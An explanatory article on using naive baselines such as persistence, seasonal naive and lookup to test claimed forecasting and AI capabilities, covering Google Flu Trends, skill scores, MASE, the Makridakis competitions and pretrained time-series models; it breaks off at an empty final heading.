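# Naive Baselines as a Test of Claimed AI Capabilities

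## What a naive baseline is and how to score against one

A naive baseline is a deliberately simple method, with little or no learning, that an evaluator runs on the same test as an AI system. Examples include forecasting that tomorrow's temperature will equal today's and returning the stored answer to the most similar question in a database. The comparison matters because a system may score well because it has generalized or because the test is easy in some way that a much cruder method could also exploit. A system generalizes when it performs correctly on items that its training data does not already answer, exactly or nearly. Forecasters have made such comparisons since at least the 1970s, most visibly in the competitions that Spyros Makridakis organized.

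### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figure for each week on the following Friday. Google's estimate came from search queries and was ready when the week ended. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million queries and combined them in a linear formula, which they fitted to data from 2003 to 2007 and tested on data from 2007 to 2008. The estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

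That number is weaker evidence than it looks. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) points out that correlation ignores constant bias, so forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. The model then missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google expanded the model to about 160 variables, and the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

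Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that has no parameters and predicts that this week's share will equal the last share the CDC published. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule had a mean absolute error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The rule was closer in most weeks in each of the ten US surveillance regions.

The comparison was flawed because the rule used the CDC's final figures, which include revisions from late reports and which no forecaster had at the time. With the figures as first released, the rule still had the smaller error, 0.27 against Google's 0.42. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, had raised this problem and run a fuller test, comparing Google's estimates with a standard statistical forecast from first-release data. Leaving out the 2012/13 season, when Google's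 errors were enormous, the mean squared error was 0.301 for the statistical forecast and 0.382 for Google. When they corrected Google's estimates with official figures from preceding weeks, the error fell to 0.215. The search data did carry information about flu, but Google's model on its own did not give a better estimate than recent official counts already did.

Researchers disagree about why the simple rule won. Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit its simplicity and the speed with which it adapts when an outbreak breaks the usual winter pattern. The Oxford economist Castle, in a *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agrees that testing complex models against simple rules should be the norm, but doubts that simplicity itself makes forecasts more accurate. The baseline is useful whoever is right, because it only has to show what score a simple method can reach.

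### The kinds of baseline

Each baseline tests a different rival explanation of a good score, so the right one depends on which explanation is plausible for the task.

| Baseline | Its answer | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence forecast | The last value observed | The quantity changes slowly |
| Seasonal naive forecast | The value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same weekday last week | The calendar accounts for the pattern |
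| Average | The mean of past or training values | Most answers lie near a typical value |
| Sum of known effects | The separately measured effects of the parts, added up | The parts act independently |
| Lookup baseline, or nearest-neighbour retrieval | The answer of the most similar stored example, unchanged | Test items resemble training items |
| Doing nothing | Zero, no change, or no assistance | The result would have come about anyway, or the metric rewards an empty answer |

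*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that persistence is the best forecast in theory for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise. Any model that beats persistence on such a series has done so by chance. Stock prices and wind speeds are close to random walks. Plots are a poor guide in these cases because a persistence forecast that updates at every step looks like the true curve shifted one step to the right. Readers see the small horizontal gap and miss the vertical gap, which is the error. In business, half of the forecasts across several companies did not improve on persistence, according to a finding cited in *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook.

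Persistence is too weak a baseline for data with a clear cycle. Electricity demand at 3 a.m. is a poor predictor of demand at 6 p.m., so almost any model that has learned the daily cycle will beat it. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the seasonal naive forecast as the minimum for such series, and criticize papers at leading machine-learning conferences for using non-seasonal methods instead. The choice still needs checking against the data. Flu has an obvious yearly season, yet repeating the previous year's value gave Katsikopoulos and colleagues an error of 0.73, far worse than persistence, because flu years differ so much.

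The average is the usual baseline when cases have no natural order, or when the forecast reaches so far ahead that recent values no longer help. Weather services use the climatological average, the mean temperature at a station for that day of the year, which anyone can look up without knowing today's weather.

For combinations, a naive baseline is the sum of the known individual effects. Suppose one drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and another by 6. The additive baseline predicts that the pair will lower it by 16. If the true figure is 16, a model's correct prediction is no evidence that it can predict how the drugs interact, because addition gives the same answer. Only pairs whose combined effect differs from the sum can test that ability.

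How well a lookup performs depends on how it measures similarity. A lookup that matches exact wording will miss a paraphrase with the same answer. The oracle nearest neighbour, the stored example closest to the true answer, gives a useful upper limit on how well any lookup could do. Picking it requires knowing the true answer.

A do-nothing baseline is useful because it exposes tests on which an empty answer scores well. For example, if a treatment leaves most measurements unchanged, a prediction of "no change" will be accurate for most of them.

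### The skill score

The skill score puts a comparison with a baseline into one number:

skill = 1 − (error of the model ÷ error of the baseline)

A score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means a perfect forecast. Negative scores, which have no lower limit, mean the baseline was better. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, specifies that both errors must come from the same test data.

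Suppose a model has an average error of 3. If persistence has an error of 4 on the same data, the model's skill is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. If the historical average has an error of 10, the same forecasts have a skill of 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. A report could truthfully say that the model removes 25% or 70% of the error, but 70% is easier to reach because the historical average is a poor forecast. With the flu figures, the choice of baseline even changes the sign of the skill. On first-release data, always predicting zero gives an error of 1.94, so Google Flu Trends has a skill of 0.78 against that baseline, but −0.56 against persistence.

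A skill score measures progress towards a perfect forecast, which may not be possible. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* makes this criticism of skill scores for probabilistic forecasts, where uncertainty about the starting conditions limits what any forecaster can achieve. The criticism also applies to the example above. If unavoidable noise keeps every forecast's error at 2.5 or more, the highest attainable skill against persistence is 0.375, and a model with a skill of 0.25 has already made two-thirds of the possible gain.

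Benchmarks with many tasks have to average the results. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, divides the model's error by the baseline's on each task and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. A model that halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another then gets a skill of zero, as it should. An ordinary mean of 0.5 and 2 would give 1.25, and so a skill of −0.25. The geometric mean also keeps the ranking of models the same when the baseline changes, because a new baseline multiplies every model's average ratio by the same factor, except where ratios are so extreme that the benchmark caps them. To check whether a difference between two models would hold for a different choice of tasks, Shchur and colleagues resample the tasks 1,000 times and report the range of results.

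The choice of baseline affects the size of a skill score, though it may not change how models rank. *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists the pretrained forecasting model Chronos-2 at 35.5% skill on fev-bench, where zero means matching the seasonal naive forecast. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) instead defines zero as matching a forecast that repeats the last observed value. A score of 35% would therefore represent a different achievement on each leaderboard, even if the tasks were the same.

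### MASE

The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, looks like a skill score turned upside down, and readers often take it for one. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced it to solve a different problem, that of averaging errors across series in different units. Percentage errors had been the common solution, but they divide by the actual value and break down when that value is zero, as it often is for daily stock returns or for sales of a slow-moving product. MASE divides by the typical movement of the series:

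MASE = (mean absolute error on the test period) ÷ (mean absolute error of the naive forecast on the earlier part of the same series)

In the original version, the naive forecast in the denominator is one-step-ahead persistence. Many benchmarks, including fev-bench, use the seasonal version instead. For monthly data, the denominator is then the average difference between each month and the same month a year earlier. The measure is unreliable for series that hardly change, because the denominator is close to zero.

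MASE divides a model's error in the test period by the naive forecast's error in an earlier period, so a MASE of 1 does not mean that the model tied with the naive forecast on the test. Suppose a series moved by 2 units per step on average during the earlier period, which makes the denominator 2. If the test period is turbulent and persistence has an error of 5 there, a model with an error of 4 gets a MASE of 2.0, which looks like failure, although the model beat persistence with a skill of 0.20. If the test period is calm and persistence has an error of only 1, a model with an error of 1.6 gets a MASE of 0.8, which looks like success, although its skill is −0.60. The mismatch grows when the test may ask for forecasts many steps ahead, because errors usually increase with distance and the original denominator counts only errors one step ahead.

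On short-horizon tasks from the GIFT-Eval benchmark, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports scores for the seasonal naive forecast from 1.14 to 3.92 on a variant of MASE. A model that scores 1.5 could therefore be well ahead of the baseline or well behind it, depending on the group of series. The paper corrects for this by dividing each model's score by the seasonal naive forecast's score in the same setting. Fev-bench does the same when it computes skill from MASE values. On a single series, the denominators cancel, leaving the ratio of the two forecasts' errors on the test period.

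### Splitting the test by similarity to the training data

For forecasting, one score per baseline may be enough. A lookup baseline needs separate scores for test items with and without a close relative in the training data, because its success depends on that difference and a total score hides it.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the training data contains near-duplicates of 40 of them, which is a form of contamination. An evaluator runs a lookup baseline and a model on all 100 questions and counts the correct answers from each.

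| | 40 questions with near-duplicates | 60 other questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Model | 38 | 30 | 68 |

The totals, 68 for the model and 50 for copying, suggest that the model is moderately better than copying. Both score 38 on the near-duplicates, so we can't tell from those questions whether the model copied the answers or worked them out. The evidence of generalization comes from the 60 unfamiliar questions, where the model got 30 right (50%) and copying got 12 (20%). The model's accuracy on these questions is well below the overall 68% that would appear in a headline. Sixty questions is also a small sample. If the two results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gap of 30 percentage points runs from about 14 to 46.

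The totals also depend on the mix of questions. If every success rate stays the same but the test has 80 near-duplicates and 20 other questions, lookup gets 80 right and the model gets 86. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 6 even though the model hasn't changed.

Structural biologists have built a test of this kind for co-folding models, which predict how a protein and a small molecule (a ligand) fit together in three dimensions. The benchmark, Runs N' Poses, has 2,600 complexes dated after the models' training cutoff, each scored for how closely its ligand's position and shape match something in the training data. According to *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026), results on the benchmark showed that the models largely memorize ligand positions. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) looks only at the 90 ligands in the band least similar to the training data, where AlphaFold3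 succeeds on about 29%. How much generalization that 29% represents depends on how often copying the ligand position from the most similar training example would succeed on the same 90 ligands.

All of this depends on measuring the right kind of similarity. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests how well co-folding models predict binding strength, which is a different task from predicting position, and sorts the test items by both ligand and protein family. Accuracy rises with the training data's coverage of the protein family, but not with the similarity of the ligand. For that task, an evaluator who split the test by ligand alone would count many items as unfamiliar even though the training data covered their protein families well.

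## The Makridakis forecasting competitions

The M competitions are public tests of forecasting methods. Spyros Makridakis and his co-organizers published the results of the first in 1982 and of the fifth, M5, in 2020. The organizers usually collect many real series, such as monthly sales or yearly population counts, and hold back the last stretch of each one. Entrants forecast that stretch from the earlier data. The organizers then score every entry against the held-back values, and score simple, published methods the same way as benchmarks.

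This design guards against several ways of making a new method look better than it is. Entrants can't tune a method to values they have never seen, and a lucky result on one series has little effect among thousands. The benchmarks are also scored on the same series and with the same error measure as the entries, so nobody can pick a weak comparison afterwards. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) count the 1982 competition as the first of its kind to let participants submit forecasts, because in earlier studies the researchers had supplied all the methods themselves. One of those studies had caused a dispute over that practice.

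### The first results and the statisticians' objections

Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, compared forecasting methods on 111 time series and presented the results to the Royal Statistical Society. Simple methods did better than the ARIMA models of George Box and Gwilym Jenkins (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020). An ARIMA model predicts each value from a linear formula of earlier values and earlier errors, and analysts then chose its form by studying each series. A typical simple method was exponential smoothing, which forecasts a weighted average of past values, with less weight on older ones.

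In *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, the statistician Rob Hyndman quotes from the discussion that followed. Maurice Priestley said that a method's performance depends on finding the model that the series follows. Chris Chatfield doubted the analysts' skill, and said they were "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". Makridakis and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted Priestley's theory.

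Some theorists also argued that the result was impossible, because many simple methods are special cases of ARIMA and a special case could not beat the general model. This is true for the data used to fit the model, where the general model can always match the special case, but not for later data. Suppose a series is a random walk, for which persistence is the best forecast. Persistence has no parameters to estimate, but an analyst who fits a more general ARIMA model to 50 noisy observations will estimate its parameters slightly wrong, and those errors carry over into every forecast.

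Makridakis responded to the charge of incompetence by letting experts run their own methods. In *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) reported results for 24 methods on up to 1,001 series. They held back the last 6 values of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. The Box-Jenkins procedure took its expert more than an hour per series, so he ran it on a sample of 111.

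The findings were more qualified than the common summary, "simple beats complex". The paper compared seasonally adjusted simple exponential smoothing with four more elaborate methods that had also forecast all 1,001 series. Average ranks over the whole collection did not differ significantly, but all four elaborate methods ranked significantly better on yearly series and significantly worse on monthly series. The paper suggested, only as a hypothesis, that sophistication does not help when the data contain a lot of randomness, as monthly figures do. The ranking of methods also changed with the error measure, and averaging the forecasts of a few methods improved accuracy.

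M2, whose results appeared in 1993, was much smaller, with 29 series. Simple methods again did as well as or better than sophisticated ones, according to *Forecasting Accuracy and System Complexity* (1995).

M3, published in 2000, used 3,003 time series and was the first of the competitions to include a neural network. Its main benchmark was Naive 2, a persistence forecast with a seasonal adjustment. The error measure was sMAPE, which expresses each error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual value. Over forecasts up to 18 steps ahead, the average error was 15.5% for Naive 2, 14.4% for simple exponential smoothing, 14.1% for the neural network and 14.0% for a Box-Jenkins entry. A new method called Theta had the lowest error of the leading entries, at 13.0%.

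Makridakis and Hibon read M3 as confirming their earlier findings. Hyndman is less sure, because neither of the two best methods was obviously simple. One was ForecastPro, a commercial package that chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series. The other was Theta, which its inventors described in a complicated way. Three years later, Hyndman and a co-author showed that Theta amounted to averaging a straight-line trend with a form of exponential smoothing.

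### The 2018 comparison with machine learning

By the 2010s, hundreds of papers had proposed machine-learning methods for forecasting. According to *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018), most reported satisfactory accuracy without comparing their methods with simple statistical ones or even a naive forecast. The three researchers had become suspicious of a 2017 paper that claimed good forecasts of stock prices, which are close to random walks. They asked both of its authors for the details needed to replicate it, and neither replied. They decided to run their own comparison.

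"Statistical and Machine Learning Forecasting Methods: Concerns and Ways Forward" (2018) compared ten machine-learning methods, most of them neural networks, with eight statistical methods, including Naive 2. It used 1,045 monthly series from M3, each between 81 and 126 months long, and held back the last 18 months of each. The table gives the sMAPE for some of the methods. The paper tested only the two best machine-learning methods on longer horizons.

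| Method | One month ahead | Average over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 7.19% | 11.28% |
| Theta | 7.23% | 10.89% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 7.25% | 11.26% |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.17% | 12.09% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (a basic neural network) | 8.39% | 12.29% |
| Naive 2 | 8.58% | 12.77% |
| LSTM (a neural network with a memory) | 11.67% | not tested |

In forecasts one month ahead, every statistical method except Naive 2 had a lower error than every machine-learning method. Naive 2 beat eight of the ten machine-learning methods on sMAPE and seven on MASE, although the paper's text mentions only half. Over 18 months, the gap was narrower on MASE. The Bayesian neural network scored 0.93, slightly better than simple exponential smoothing at 0.97 and slightly worse than Theta at 0.90.

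Makridakis and his colleagues attributed the result mainly to overfitting, in which a method learns the noise in past data along with the pattern. The multi-layer perceptron fitted the past more closely than ARIMA did, with a fitting error of 2.11% against 2.59%, yet its forecasts were worse. The three methods with the closest fit were among the worst forecasters. The software chose ARIMA's form using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, which helps prevent overfitting. The neural networks had no equally direct check, and each had to learn from a single series of about a hundred values.

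ARIMA was once in a similar position to machine learning. Its error on monthly data fell from 17.9% in the 1982 competition to 11.28% in the 2018 study. The two figures come from different series, so they don't measure progress cleanly, but its authors credit much of the drop to better automatic model selection. They expected machine learning to improve in the same way, and asked journals to require benchmarks and published data in the meantime.

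### M4: pure machine learning loses and a hybrid wins

M4 ran from January to May 2018 with 100,000 series. The organizers predicted that machine-learning methods would not be more accurate than simple ones. In *The M4 Competition* (2018), they reported that all six pure machine-learning entries did worse than the main benchmark, a combination of three simple statistical methods. Only one of the six beat Naive 2.

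The prediction was still partly wrong. The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network, which processes a series step by step. His method's average sMAPE was close to 10% lower than the benchmark's. The runner-up averaged the forecasts of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, using weights set by a machine-learning algorithm. According to the software company SAS, the top two methods took 6 and 32 days to forecast all 100,000 series on standard hardware, while persistence took 12 seconds.

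*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) cites later work in which the median of four statistical methods was about as accurate as the top two M4 entries. The official benchmark was therefore weaker than the best simple combination, which accounts for part of the 10% margin over it.

### Whether the tests were fair to machine learning

Robert Fildes, who co-authored the 1982 study, objected to the conclusion that machine-learning methods are generally less accurate. In *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, he argues that their performance depends heavily on how the analyst prepares the data, and that M4 entrants applied them automatically to the full set of series. He and a colleague had used machine learning carefully on one retail dataset and improved on standard benchmarks by more than 10%. But he also called it "fanciful" to expect off-the-shelf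 machine learning to improve accuracy automatically.

Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, agree that the weak M4 entries were out-of-the-box models not adapted to forecasting. They also report a dispute over labeling methods as statistical or machine learning. Smyl's winning method combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, so calling it either one is arbitrary. Other critics pointed out that M4 supplied only the time series, without the prices, promotions or other information a business would have.

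The 2018 comparison is open to the same objection. The authors looked for the best way to prepare the data for one method, the multi-layer perceptron, and used it for the other nine. To save computing time, they also gave the LSTM the same small network for every series. Better preparation might have narrowed the gap but probably would not have closed it. The perceptron's lowest error under any preparation they tried was 7.96%, while every statistical method except Naive 2 had an error of 7.32% or below.

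The objection does limit what M4 can prove. A benchmark tests only the submitted entries, and six poor entries are weak evidence of what a stronger team could do with the same kind of model. But the objection doesn't justify the earlier papers' claims of success without any benchmark, because their authors were responsible for showing an improvement.

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, already offered better evidence of what stronger teams could do. Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six forecasting contests held there between 2014 and 2018. They ran the naive and seasonal naive forecasts on each contest and compared the winner with the better of the two. The winners' errors were 27% to 74% lower. Methods that were mostly statistical won the first two contests, and gradient-boosted decision trees and neural networks won the other four. Gradient boosting builds many small decision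 trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

The largest of these gains also shows how much the choice of benchmark can inflate a winner's advantage. In a contest to forecast daily sales for the Rossmann drugstore chain, the winner's error was 74% below that of the seasonal naive forecast. It was 31% below that of another simple method, which predicted the median of past sales for the same store, weekday, year and promotion status. Much of the 74% came from using information about promotions, which the seasonal naive forecast ignored.

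### M5: machine learning wins

M5 took place on Kaggle in 2020 and addressed several criticisms of M4. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily unit sales for 3,049 products in ten stores. Teams forecast 30,490 series, one for each product in each store, 28 days ahead. The organizers summed these forecasts by department, store and state, for a total of 42,840 series. Teams also received prices, a calendar of holidays and events, and the days on which stores accepted food-assistance benefits.

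Many products sell nothing on most days, so a measure based on absolute errors, such as MASE, would have rewarded teams for forecasting close to zero. The organizers instead used a version of MASE with squared errors and gave more weight to series with higher dollar sales.

The organizers ran 24 benchmarks and chose three to compare with the 5,507 teams. The best of the 24 was a form of exponential smoothing that forecasts each product in each store and adds up those forecasts. The table gives the share of teams that beat each of the three, first with the forecast that counted and then with the best forecast they submitted at any time.

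| Benchmark | Share of teams that beat it | Share if each team's best submission had counted |
|---|---|---|
| Naive (persistence) | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Seasonal naive | 35.8% | 48.8% |
| Best exponential smoothing | 7.5% | 12.2% |

More than half the teams did worse than persistence. This is weak evidence about machine learning in general, because the organizers don't know what methods most teams used, and 2,939 teams stopped submitting before the final test phase began. The difference between the two columns is more informative. It shows that many teams had a better forecast and failed to choose it, probably because their own checks on earlier data had misled them. Reporting only each team's best attempt would have hidden that failure.

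YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience, won M5. He built 220 models with LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, and averaged six of them for each series. In the organizers' figures, his error was about 0.52, compared with 0.67 for the best exponential smoothing benchmark and 0.85 for seasonal naive. His skill score was therefore about 0.22 against exponential smoothing (an error 22.4% lower) and 0.39 against seasonal naive. All of the top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by more than 14%. According to Makridakis and colleagues, M5 was the first M competition in which all the top methods were pure machine learning and significantly better than every statistical benchmark.

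### What had changed

The largest change was probably the move to training each model on many series at once, which forecasters call cross-learning. Essentially all of the top 50 teams in M5 did this, whereas each neural network in the 2018 comparison was trained on one series of about a hundred values. A model trained on thousands of products can estimate the effect of a weekend or a holiday much more reliably than a model trained on only one. M5 suited this approach because its series were related and covered the same dates, while most series in earlier competitions were unrelated. M5 also had far more data, with up to 58 million daily values in the product series alone, while no series in M3 had more than 126 observations.

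The extra variables helped too. When the organizers added information about promotions and events to some statistical methods, exponential smoothing improved by about 6% and ARIMA by 13%. The comparison may therefore have been unfair to the exponential smoothing benchmark, which used none of this information, while the winners did. That doesn't explain Im's result, however, because the version of exponential smoothing that used promotions and events had an error of about 0.68, no better than the benchmark.

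The top 50 teams improved on exponential smoothing by an average of 40% for Walmart's total sales but only about 3% for individual products, where some of these teams did worse than the benchmark. Sales of a single product in a single store are mostly noise over a few weeks, which leaves little for any method to learn. The rankings also depended on the weighting by dollar sales. When the organizers ranked the top 50 teams by their accuracy on each series, with all series counting equally, Im came 13th and the runner-up 47th. The organizers caution that results from one retailer may not carry over to other kinds of data.

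Exponential smoothing was among the simple methods in the 1982 competition and was still the benchmark in 2020. For decades, comparisons with it had shown that more sophisticated forecasts, including most of those from neural networks, were no better than existing methods. That record made the M5 result convincing, because the winning machine learning forecasts had errors more than a fifth lower than those of an exponential smoothing benchmark. However, the M5 winners had trained their models on the history of the products they were forecasting, so the result did not show whether a pretrained model could do as well on series outside its training data.

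## Pretrained time-series models against copying and persistence

A pretrained forecasting model, also called a time-series foundation model, is a neural network trained once on a large collection of time series. Users give it the recent history of their own series, called the context, and it returns a forecast without further training. This is called zero-shot forecasting. The best-known families are Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai.

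*A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Sen and Zhou, 2024) announced the first TimesFM, which Google trained on 100 billion time points. TimesFM-3 followed on 31 August 2026, with 330 million parameters and more than a trillion training points. It divides each series into blocks of 32 values and processes them much as a language model processes words. According to *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), the model ranks first among pretrained models on three benchmarks, including GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. The model card for Amazon's *Chronos-2* claims the best zero-shot accuracy among public models on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. Salesforce's *Introducing Moirai 2.0* claims the lowest MASE on GIFT-Eval among models not trained on the benchmark's test data.

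A model could rank high on these benchmarks without general forecasting ability. Many series repeat themselves, so a model could do well by copying an earlier part of the context. It may also have trained on the test series. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites an audit of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 of these models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data.

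### Context parroting

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, tested the first explanation with a lookup baseline whose only database is the context itself. The method has four steps:

1. Take the last few values of the context.
2. Compare them with every earlier stretch of the same length that does not overlap them, and find the closest match.
3. Copy everything that followed the match, up to the end of the context, and use it as the forecast.
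4. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied values.

Suppose the context is 10, 14, 20, 17, 11, 15 and the method matches two values at a time. The last two values are 11 and 15, and the closest earlier pair is 10 and 14. The method repeats the values that followed that pair, so the forecast is 20, 17, 11, 15, then 20 again, and so on. It requires no training, and its one setting, the number of values to match, has little effect on accuracy.

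Zhang and Gilpin took the idea from Chronos, which they had earlier seen forecast by copying. They suggest that the copying comes from induction heads, circuits that form in language models during training. If A was followed by B earlier in a sequence, an induction head predicts B when A appears again.

The main test used 135 simulated chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, and the Lyapunov time is how long they take to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Measuring forecasts in Lyapunov times allows a fair comparison between fast and slow systems. Each model received 512 points, or about 17 Lyapunov times, and forecast the next 10 Lyapunov times. The table shows how many Lyapunov times the forecasts stayed close to the truth, and their mean absolute error after one Lyapunov time, on series scaled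 to a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Time before the forecast fails | Error after one Lyapunov time |
|---|---|---|
| Context parroting | 2.15 | 0.233 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.297 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 1.07 | 0.440 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.377 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.491 |

Moirai 2.0 and DynaMix, a model pretrained specifically on chaotic systems, also had larger errors than parroting in the main comparison. Parroting needed about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did.

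Chronos often copies, and it came closest to parroting. TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt instead failed by producing forecasts that soon flattened out towards the average. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this in TimesFM and Time-MoE to training on squared error, which favors a middle value when the future is uncertain.

On four other systems the results were closer. For forecasts 50 steps ahead, parroting had the lowest mean absolute error on measured electronic circuits (0.083, against 0.111 for Chronos) and on electrocardiograms (0.624, against 0.684 for Moirai). It tied with Moirai on simulated coupled oscillators. On a simulated turbulent flow, Moirai (0.382) and Time-MoE (0.394) had slightly lower errors than parroting (0.403), although the paper's abstract lists turbulence among the systems where parroting did better. The gaps on turbulence and electrocardiograms are small compared with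 the variation between individual forecasts, which had standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.4.

Researchers also judge forecasts of chaotic systems by whether the long-run pattern looks right, because no point forecast stays accurate for long. Parroting did well on this too, even though its output eventually repeats in a loop and a chaotic system never repeats exactly. The loop consists of real values from the system, so its distribution and rhythm are close to correct. A good score on such measures is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how a system works.

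Copying can also produce improvement with longer contexts. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024), Toni Liu and colleagues found that language models' one-step forecasts improve with context length according to a power law. Zhang and Gilpin obtained this kind of curve from copying alone. A longer context contains closer matches, and the distance to the best match shrinks roughly in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the context length and d is the system's fractal dimension, a measure of how widely its states spread out. If d is 2, four times as much context roughly halves the distance, and the one-step error falls with it.

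### Where copying has to fail

Parroting can only output values already in the context, so it fails on a series with a trend. In the series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, the closest earlier match for 18 and 20 is 14 and 16, so parroting forecasts 18, 20, 18, 20. If the trend continues, the true values are 22, 24, 26 and 28. Parroting then has an average error of 6, compared with 5 for persistence, which forecasts 20 every time.

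Copying also fails on a random walk, even with a perfect match. Persistence misses the next value by one random step. Copying adds the step that followed the earlier match, which is unrelated to the next step, so its error contains two unrelated steps and its expected squared error is about twice that of persistence.

Zhang and Gilpin acknowledge that parroting assumes the series follows the same pattern throughout. They hope that a version able to handle drift will one day replace the naive and seasonal naive forecasts as a general baseline. Chronos can do more than copy, since they also found that it beats parroting when the context is short, partly because it continues local trends well.

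They go further and write that a model unable to beat parroting "arguably has failed to learn the underlying physics of the system". This is a fair challenge to claims about physical systems, but it has little bearing on sales, prices or web traffic, where drift is common and parroting was never tested. For those series, the relevant baselines are still persistence, the seasonal naive forecast and simple statistical methods such as Theta.

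### Testing on data from after the release

The second explanation, that a model trained on the test series, requires a different test. If every test value dates from after the model's release, the model cannot have memorized any of them. An evaluator can use this test even when the developer has not disclosed the training data.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, ran a test of this kind. They gave 13 forecasters the data up to 1 January 2026 and scored them on what followed. Four forecasters were classical: seasonal naive, Theta, and automatic versions of exponential smoothing and ARIMA. Three were machine-learning models trained on each group of series, and six were pretrained. The forecasts reached 48 hours ahead for hourly data, 14 steps for daily data, 13 weeks for weekly data and 8 months for monthly data. The table gives the average MASE, where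 lower is better.

| Group (number of series) | Seasonal naive | Best classical method | Best model trained on the group | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily (500) | 1.080 | 0.928 (ARIMA) | 0.870 | 0.689 (TimesFM-3) |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly (500) | 1.642 | 1.499 (Theta) | 1.202 | 1.073 (TimesFM-3) |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly (500) | 0.822 | 0.746 (Theta) | 0.786 | 0.620 (Chronos-2) |
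| Weather, hourly (300) | 1.359 | 1.191 (ARIMA) | 1.093 | 1.043 (Chronos-2) |
| Air quality, hourly (379) | 1.142 | 1.024 (ARIMA) | 0.903 | 0.895 (Chronos-2) |
| Danish electricity, hourly (46) | 1.443 | 1.045 (Theta) | 1.227 | 1.155 (Chronos-2) |
| Exchange rates, daily (29) | 2.405 | 2.405 (seasonal naive) | 2.539 | 2.390 (Chronos-2) |

The pretrained models won the first five groups. Picking the best of six after seeing the results slightly overstates their advantage, but in these groups even the worst of the six beat every classical method. The margin over models trained on the group was often smaller. On air quality, Chronos-2 needed no training on the series but was less than 1% better than N-BEATS, a neural network that had trained on them.

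On electricity, all six pretrained models had a higher average error than Theta. Moghadasi and Ghaderi take this as a lack of evidence for an advantage, not as proof that the models are worse, because the group is small and the best pretrained models did not differ significantly from Theta when ranked series by series.

On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from any other. Chronos-2 scored 2.390 and seasonal naive 2.405, a skill of less than 0.01. The test did not include plain persistence, the natural baseline for a currency. Adding it would probably have made little difference, because exponential smoothing, which comes close to persistence on such series, scored 2.468. The evidence is also thin because the European Central Bank quotes all 29 rates against the euro, so one movement of the euro during those two weeks would have affected every series.

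The argument depends on the models' release dates. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that all six models were public before 1 January 2026, but only five were. Chronos-Bolt dates from before 2025, and Google released TimesFM-2.5 in September 2025. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) appeared in October 2025, and *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) followed in November. The exception is TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026. The hourly, daily and weekly test periods had ended by early April, so their values were available months before that release.

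TimesFM-3 probably did not train on them. The download page, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, gives November 2023 as the cutoff for Wikipedia page views and the end of 2022 for Google search data. But it gives no dates for the synthetic and augmented data, and the test was meant to avoid relying on a developer's documentation. The main result does not depend on TimesFM-3. Without it, the pretrained models still win the same five groups, and the best error is 0.695 on daily page views, from TimesFM-2.5, and 1.089 on weekly page views.

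### Familiarity with a domain

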